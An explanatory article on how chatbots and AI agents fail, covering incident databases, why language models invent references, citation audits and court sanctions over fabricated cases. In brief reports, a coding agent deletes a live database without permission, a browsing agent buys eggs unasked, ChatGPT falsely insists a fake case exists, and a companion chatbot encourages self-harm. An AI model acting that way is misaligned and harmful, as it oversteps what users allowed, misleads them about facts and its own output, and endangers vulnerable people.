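# How chatbots and AI agents have failed: invented references, rants, encouragement of self-harm and deleted databases

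## Chatbots, agents and the public record of their failures

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in writing. An AI agent is a similar program that can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer or sending email. Both are built on language models, and both have failed publicly in a few recurring ways. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists a court brief from July 2025 in which the law firm Boies Schiller, reportedly using AI, allegedly cited a case that does not exist. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, opens with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 declared its love for a journalist who was trying to steer it back to ordinary search. The study also covers a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a companion chatbot from the company Chai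 that had encouraged him towards self-sacrifice. It also reports that in July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's live business database without permission.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. It handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For any stretch of text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running it then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of three hundred words takes some four hundred such rounds. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

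P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens that came next in a very large body of text.

If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.93 and "Sydney" 0.05, about one run in twenty will name Sydney, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. The model on its own has only these probabilities and does not check the sentence against a list of capitals, though developers can add a web search or some other check. Once "Sydney" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later step, so the sentences that follow will tend to fit it.

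Without further training, a language model continues text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example conversations written in the style they want. Then people or other models rate or compare candidate answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable. In programming and mathematics, an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests, can replace the rater. The result is a persona, typically a polite and helpful assistant that declines some requests. Because post-training shifts probabilities, behaviour that the raters disliked becomes rare but still possible. Post-training also reinforces whatever the ratings reward, which may differ from what the developers intended.

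The model's internal numbers normally stay fixed during a conversation. The information specific to that conversation is in the context, which is all the text the model can take into account at once. The context usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or the business operating the chatbot, which the user often cannot see. The user's messages and the model's replies follow. The whole conversation serves as input for each new reply, so a strange reply early on can affect later ones. The context has a maximum length, and when a conversation exceeds it, the software must drop or summarise part of the text. Products that "remember" a user from one day to the next mostly do so by adding notes on earlier conversations to the context.

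Post-training teaches a model to give the system prompt priority over other text, but the model receives both through the same channel. Wang and colleagues therefore see a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the system weighs against others, which doesn't block the prohibited action.

### From text to action

A chatbot becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. They describe each tool, and the format for calling it, in the model's context. When the model's output contains a call in that format, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of steps. What the agent can access depends on its credentials, the passwords and keys that the software holds for it.

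Suppose a user wants to delete the temporary files of a project stored in a folder called "shop". The right command is `rm -r shop/tmp`, but the model outputs `rm -r shop`, which deletes the entire project and bypasses the recycle bin. In a chatbot, the command has no effect until the user runs it. The user may spot the missing part, ask what the command does, or run it and lose the project. An agent with access to a command line can make the same error and run the command immediately, and the first thing the user reads may be a message that the clean-up is complete.

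The same is true of errors much less serious than a deletion. Wang and colleagues mention a user who asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. They point out that the same request would have returned a list if Operator's tools had only allowed it to report what it found.

They define an agent broadly, as a system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy, and takes actions toward a user's goals. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how much the system does between points of human involvement, so their 695 incidents include plain conversations with chatbots as well as crashes of cars under driver assistance. Other researchers distinguish more firmly between what a system says and what it does. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) put false information that misled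 someone in one category and wrong actions, such as an agent deleting files, in another.

### Two public repositories

The public learns of most failures of chatbots and AI agents through news reports, court papers and users' posts. Two public repositories collect these accounts, and much of the research on AI failures starts from them.

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, records events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Anyone may submit a report through a web form, and editors decide what becomes an entry. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the criteria in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An entry requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The system must also have helped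 to cause the event, meaning that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without it. Later articles, lawsuits and fines go into the existing entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found between one and 58 reports per incident.

The guide normally excludes errors that nobody relied on, as well as hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as if they were true) that stay inside testing or private drafting. If a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and removes it, the database gets no entry, but it may get one if the lawyer files the brief with the case still in it. The number of entries about court filings therefore depends as much on how often lawyers fail to check, and how often a judge or an opponent notices, as on how often models invent cases.

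The editors also don't establish what happened. The guide describes the entries as publicly documented allegations, which explains the frequent "reportedly" and "allegedly" in their titles. If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting anything, the "allegedly" stays.

The second repository is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and grew into an open resource independent of government and industry. It covers more than the first repository, including controversies as well as harms, and algorithms and automation that few people would call AI. Like the first, it accepts submissions from anyone. AIAAIC says in its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, that it will review each submission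 against set criteria and is particularly interested in cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system added to the controversy.

Wang and colleagues took a snapshot of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC on 17 June 2026, when the first held 1,505 entries and the second 2,249. To measure the overlap, they compared the incidents with the word "agent" in the title, 16 from the first and 20 from the second. Six appeared in both, so 24 of the 30 distinct incidents were in only one repository. That is a small sample, but their wider search also found little overlap, with just 29 duplicates among 979 candidate records from the two sources. Since each repository lacks so many of the other's incidents, many more are presumably in neither.

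Later counts vary widely by source. By the end of July 2026, the serial numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1618, according to Atherton, though editors retire some numbers when they merge entries. Allmendinger and colleagues, using data from early September, counted 2,872 incidents in the two repositories combined. That is well below the 3,754 entries of June, in part because they merged records of the same event and included only incidents from 2016 on. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a third monitor, which compiles entries automatically from news articles and listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A hazard in this monitor is an event that could plausibly have led to harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the monitor groups articles within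 a rolling four-day window, so one event can produce several entries if the press covers it again a week later.

### Why the counts are not rates

In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Two years later it held more than twice as many. It would be natural to conclude that AI systems had become more dangerous, or at least that they were failing more often, but the figures cannot show that. Mengesha and colleagues separate three quantities that a raw count runs together, and their point fits into one line:

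recorded cases = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the record

If use doubles and journalists become twice as likely to write about each failure, the number of recorded failures quadruples even though the systems are as safe as before. The number can also rise while a system becomes safer per conversation.

The last factor is itself a product of six proportions. For a harm to reach a database, someone must detect it, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. If each of these six filters let through 80% of cases, about 26% would reach the database. At 50% each, fewer than 2% would. Nobody knows the true percentages, and they surely differ by kind of failure. A chatbot's shocking reply passes easily when an English-speaking user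 takes a screenshot of it, but slow harm is harder to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a discrete event to report and are probably undercounted. The same reasoning would apply to an adult whose delusion deepens over months of conversation.

The record also depends on the habits of a few people. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, against 93 for the next named contributor. Atherton openly acknowledges this effect. The 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo because election reports led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. The international press had largely ignored these cases, but the cluster doesn't show whether Kosovo has more of them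 than its neighbours.

Companies hold far better data, but they seldom contribute it. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving firms that file reports with the US securities regulator and found that the firms themselves had reported fewer than 2%. The law does little to make up for this. The EU's AI Act requires some providers and deployers to report serious incidents to authorities, which have no mandate to publish them, and California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious events, as Mengesha and colleagues describe. Even a mature reporting system would not by itself show how often failures occur. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) cites NASA's voluntary scheme for aviation reports, whose operators state that it cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

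A single entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations with US users in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two matching entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individuals and three reported safety tests. The other three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users, and these must supply nearly all of the estimated total. The number of entries rose sixfold between the two years and the estimated number of conversations rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much chatbots changed.

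The entries can provide a minimum count of failures, if the reports are accurate, and describe how a failure unfolded. Descriptions of agent failures often lack detail. For example, a reader of an entry on a deleted database may learn what was lost and who was angry about it, but not what the agent had permission to do. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), incident databases lack the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would need. Wang and colleagues add that neither repository records how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether it had to ask for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result.

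## Why language models invent references

A fabricated reference cites a work, court case or quotation that does not exist. Incident reports mostly cover fabricated references that nobody caught in time, so researchers measure how often models produce them by asking models for references and looking up each one.

### How a false citation comes about

Suppose a student asks a chatbot without web search for a 2019 paper on fatigue cracks in steel bridges. The request makes a citation by far the most likely kind of text to come next. For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models questions with and without a request for references, and none of the 3,030 answers given without that request contained a formal citation. The training text contains a vast number of citations, and a model learns their form as reliably as it learns spelling, because they all follow much the same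 pattern of surname, initials, year, title, journal, volume and pages.

The model then writes the citation token by token. A surname common in bridge engineering gets a high probability, and so do title words such as "fatigue" and "steel deck". The journal might be the *Journal of Bridge Engineering*, which exists, and the volume might be 24, the right one for 2019. Each part is likely given the parts before it, but nothing guarantees that they all belong to the same paper. If the training text mentioned a suitable paper often enough, most of the probability falls on its details and the citation comes out right. Otherwise the probability is spread over many names and titles, and the model randomly draws a combination that nobody published.

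Small errors also add up. If a reference has six parts, and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, only about 53% (0.9⁶) of its references will be entirely correct.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). Each chatbot gave a title in the right field, a university and a year, but all three titles were wrong. ChatGPT named the right university but gave the title as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year as 2002. The other two gave different titles and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and at MIT in 2007.

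Because a model picks the details of an invented reference by chance, they tend to change from one attempt to the next. Naser ran prompts three times and checked the results against scholarly databases. Of the references that a model gave only once, 28.6% matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. The match rate was also higher when models agreed, at 95.6% for titles that three or more models produced and 16.5% for titles that only one produced.

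### Generating is at least as hard as checking

Kalai and colleagues, a group of four that included three people working at OpenAI, ask why this would happen even to a model trained only on true text. To answer, they compare the task of generating valid statements with the task of deciding which statements in a mixed set are valid, where half the set is drawn from the training text and half consists of plausible errors picked at random.

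Any language model can do the sorting. It computes a probability for each statement, and a simple rule accepts the statement if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The paper proves that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often the training text contains them.

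The sorting can go wrong in two ways. If a false statement lies above the cut-off, the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its weight of 1/(2|E|) in the sorting test. If a true statement lies below the cut-off, the model has given it too little probability. When δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below the cut-off, and most of those are false as long as false statements far outnumber true ones, as they do for birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

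Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. Birthdays have no such pattern, so nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a lower bound on the error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

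The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item drawn from a source will be new by the share of items seen only once so far. A text with many one-off birthdays probably comes from a world with many more that it doesn't mention at all, and on those the model can only guess. The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

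In this formula, s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The third term corrects for finite data. It lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points when N is a million and by about half a point when N is a billion.

In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that hallucinations started at about zero and rose roughly in line with the share of facts the model had seen only once.

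### What the proof leaves open

The proof assumes error-free training text, which favors the model because mistakes in the text would normally add errors. It also assumes that each fact is random and can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Predicting text tends to produce calibrated models, but post-training can change that, and the bound does not constrain a poorly calibrated model, meaning one with a large δ.

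So the result doesn't show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Miao and Kearns deliberately broke the calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Other theorists, whose work Kalai and colleagues summarise, have found a different trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some of the valid text.

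References fit the once-seen argument poorly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, notes that publications rarely appear only once, because researchers list them on web pages and CVs and other papers cite them. By this logic models should do fairly well on references, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The paper suggests that a poor model could be to blame, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This differs from missing information, because a model can then garble a paper that its training text mentioned many times. Naser's measurements below suggest that this is common.

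### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is likely to be wrong, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model asked for someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point if it names a random date, and no chance if it abstains. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave a little.

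They propose telling the model in the question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold, while an abstention scores zero. If p is the probability that the answer is right, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading the 60% guess is worth +0.6.

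The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Subtracting one point for each error would give average scores of −0.56 for o4-mini and −0.05 for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini also answered slightly more questions correctly, 21.8% against 20.2%.

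The *Nature* paper also tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This cut errors for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 but also lowered accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. A modified version picked the better answer when errors carried no penalty. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, this version raised every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the method, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

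This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage abstention, but weaker evidence that those scores are why hallucinations persist, since the researchers did not train any model under two grading rules and compare the results. GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate also shows that a developer can already choose a more cautious model and accept the lower score. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be. Their scheme, which grades each answer as right, wrong or an abstention, suits a question about a birthday better than a request for ten references, where a model could give six good ones and stop.

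### Invented, recombined and misused works

False references differ in how much of them is real, and this affects how easily a reader can catch them.

- **A wholly invented work** has a title that matches nothing. A search for the title usually exposes it.
- **A recombined work** joins real parts that don't belong together, such as an actual author, an actual journal and a title close to that of another paper. It can survive a quick look, because the author does work in the field and the journal does publish on the subject.
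- **A misused work** exists exactly as cited but does not support the claim attached to it. It passes every check of titles and links, and a reader has to open the source to notice.

Early researchers mainly counted invented references. In a 2023 study that Naser summarises, William Walters and Esther Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were invented, often with real authors' names attached to made-up titles.

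Naser's much larger audit covered 69,557 citations from ten commercial models working without search. The requests were about structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked up each citation in three scholarly databases and scored the closest match out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. Only citations with 80 points or more counted as real. Between 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of a model's citations failed this strict test. With a threshold of 65 points, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%.

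The gap between the two ranges comes from citations that nearly match a real work. The shares below follow from Naser's totals:

| Score of the closest match | Naser's description | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | confirmed | 58.3% |
| 65–79 | probably real | 24.3% |
| 50–64 | corrupted version of a real title | 12.9% |
| 30–49 | loosely inspired by a real work | 2.0% |
| below 30 | no detectable resemblance | 2.5% |

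The lower bar is better for judging whether a work exists. Naser had another model with web search check 75 citations that scored 65–79, and it found that 71 were real. It also found 8 real works among 75 citations that scored below 65. By these figures, models garble references far more often than they invent them from nothing, which fits the idea of unreliable storage. But the scores can't fully separate garbled references from invented ones. A citation with a perfect title but the wrong authors and year scores only 60, while an invented title made of common technical words may resemble one of the millions of real titles in the databases.

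The results also fit the idea that models fail more often where training text is scarce. By the strict test, the failure rate was 26.6% in AI and 50.1% in structural engineering, a field whose journals are mostly behind paywalls. In a comparison of two kinds of request, the rate was 74.1% for "recent and influential" works and 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and all ten models did worse on recent works. Newer models were not always better. The rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5). Many of the ten were small, cheap versions, so the figures may overstate the problem for the best models of the time.

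*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider spread across 13 models, from 14% invalid citations for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan. A single "hallucination rate of AI" would mean very little, because the rate depends on the model, the subject, the wording of the request and the strictness of the check.

### What search fixes and what it leaves

A model with web search can copy titles, authors and addresses from the search results instead of generating them from its internal numbers. This helps most with obscure and recent works, where its memory is weakest.

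The model may still answer without searching, or the search may find nothing useful, in which case right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that even a model connected to a database may alter bibliographic details while processing the results. Software can prevent this by copying the record directly into the reference list, so that the model only chooses which record to use.

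Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often systems with web access cite web addresses that never existed. They took the answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and tested whether each cited address opened. If it didn't, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the address as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none.

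By this test, the systems invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of their addresses. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. But this comparison depends heavily on Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a smaller share than most of the ordinary models. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't inspect either system.

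The archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented may belong to real pages that disappeared before anyone saved them. Still, the stale links suggest how the models got their addresses. Four OpenAI models cited no stale links, and all their dead links were apparently invented, which would make sense if they wrote addresses from memory. More than half of the Claude models' dead links were stale, as one would expect if they came from a slightly outdated search index.

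Dead links are easy to fix with a capable model and a program that checks addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models such a program and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, but a separate check suggested that most of these worked. The much smaller GPT-5-nano, however, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

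Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that online search had no consistent effect on whether citations were valid. They checked whole references, whereas Rao and colleagues checked only web addresses. Both results can be right, because a reference with a working link can still have a garbled list of authors.

Neither check catches real works cited for things they don't say. A 2023 audit of AI search engines, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that the sources fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or facts, or if it claimed support from a source that didn't provide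 it, so a lawyer could open a real case from a citation and still have been misled about what the court decided.

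## Invented references in courts, journals and official reports

The best-documented fabricated references come from court cases, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and a judge who penalises someone for a false one usually explains why in writing.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first such case to become widely known was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for suing under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

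According to Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit, and got a general discussion without cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. This fits Naser's later finding that models gave no formal citations until prompted for references.

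Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

The brief and the documents that followed contained all three kinds of false reference. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was entirely invented, although it had a docket number and the names of three real judges. The reference to *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* was a false combination of real parts. The Supreme Court decided a case of that name, which appears in volume 516 of its reports, but ChatGPT placed it in volume 516 of another series and attributed it to a lower court. Other cited cases were real, but they dealt with a different subject or did not contain the words quoted from them.

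Within two weeks, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had already failed to find *Varghese*, but he told the court that he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. In April LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The *Varghese* excerpt first described a lawsuit over a man's death, then another man's complaint that he had missed a flight because of overbooking. Another decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the main legal databases.

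Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for research. He penalised the lawyers under Rule 11 of the federal rules of procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs or files a court paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. LoDuca had made no inquiry, and Schwartz had kept quiet about cases he could not find. Because the court had raised the matter itself, Castel could penalise the lawyers only if he found bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to every judge named on a fake opinion. He remarked that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done in March or April.

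Even the lawyers who defended the firm listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in the first version of their brief, though they caught the mistake themselves.

### A growing list of rulings

Damien Charlotin, who teaches AI and law at HEC Paris, collects rulings of this kind in a public database. It held 121 cases in spring 2025, according to a description quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, and about 712 at the end of that year. Charlotin's own page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill AI found 2,184 there in October, including 1,492 from the United States. Charlotin had therefore added an average of about five cases a day since May.

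Charlotin normally lists a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material. He makes an exception for some decisions in which one side alleged the use of AI and nobody confirmed it, but otherwise leaves out allegations and passing mentions. He does not try to cover every fake citation in court filings. Like the incident databases, the list therefore grows with detection and reporting as well as with the number of false citations.

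The database also has four entries earlier than *Mata*, from April to June 2023, and three of them involve people who represented themselves. One of the three was a man in Western Australia whose appeal relied on authorities that the court described as fictitious. In the fourth case, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer for filing a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT.

### Who pays for the error

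Three years after *Mata*, judges were less patient, and penalties varied widely. On 9 September 2026 New Mexico's Supreme Court held the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt for failing to verify a brief appealing the murder conviction of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence. The court fined Aarons $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. According to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons told Reuters that it was an honest mistake and he had not understood how much AI could hallucinate.

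An invented witness is harder to catch than an invented case, because anyone can look up a published decision but only someone with the trial record can tell who testified. The model had a transcript and still produced false testimony, so a model's summary has to be checked against the documents even when it was given the right ones. A public defender is now handling Sandoval's appeal.

In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case, as Embry (2026) reported in *A Pox On Everyone's House*. The case was a fee dispute between a lawyer and a municipality, and both sides had filed briefs with AI-generated errors, according to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*. The main safeguard in such cases is an opponent who looks up the citations, and it is weaker if the opponent also relies on AI without checking its output.

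In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief with false citations, which the other side discovered. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the lawyer repeated the errors and obscured them instead of showing contrition. The court entered a default judgment against the defendant without deciding the merits. As in *Mata*, the lawyer's conduct after the false citations were discovered strongly influenced the ruling.

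Judges make the same mistake. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that orders by Judge Henry Wingate, who had blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges, cited invented parties and quotations and a case that does not exist. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge. The court blamed careless use of AI tools, according to Law360's *'Grave Errors'*. A judge's false citation affects people's rights at once, without first having to get past a judge as a lawyer's does, and it stands until a higher court steps in.

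Some courts now explicitly state the duty to check citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

### Counting false references in science

Scientific papers have no opposing side. Reviewers rarely look up every reference, so researchers have written programs to search through millions of them.

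Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the largest search for invented references in medicine, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team checked about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises the method. Many references include an identifier, such as a DOI, that leads to an official record of the work. A program compared that record with the reference and, if they disagreed, searched for the cited title in four databases. An AI model and human checkers then helped to remove false alarms.

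An audit of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. One paper had 18 fabricated references out of 30. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

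These figures are probably too low. The team left out references without an identifier and, as Practical Neurology points out, measured how often the references it flagged were fake but not how many fakes it missed. The study also could not establish what caused the invented references. Uncritical use of AI may be one cause, but deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, could also produce them.

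Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a statistical approach that does not label any single reference as fake. They collected 111 million references from PubMed Central and three servers for preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed items that were not academic works, cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again, finally in Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a test because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore measured how many failed before ChatGPT and counted only the increase:

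estimated hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT

If 1.0% of references had no match before and 1.4% have none now, an estimated 0.4% are invented, though nobody knows which ones.

The share of unmatched references was steady until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 the estimates were 0.39% for arXiv, 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central and 1.91% for SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. The widely quoted total of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data end in August and the researchers assumed the trend would continue. Nearly two thirds of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of the papers.

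The two studies give very different estimates of fake references in PubMed Central. The *Lancet* figures imply roughly one fake per 12,000 checked references in 2025, or 0.008%, if the papers of that year resembled the rest. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is more than thirty times as high. Much of the gap may come from references without identifiers, which only Zhao and colleagues counted. Their method would also count a rise in unmatched references that had another cause, such as a change in what authors cite, but it misses fakes that combine a real title with the wrong authors. The *Lancet* count is safer as a minimum. Both studies found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024.

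Other results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI is likely the main cause. The arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). The same was true of individual papers.

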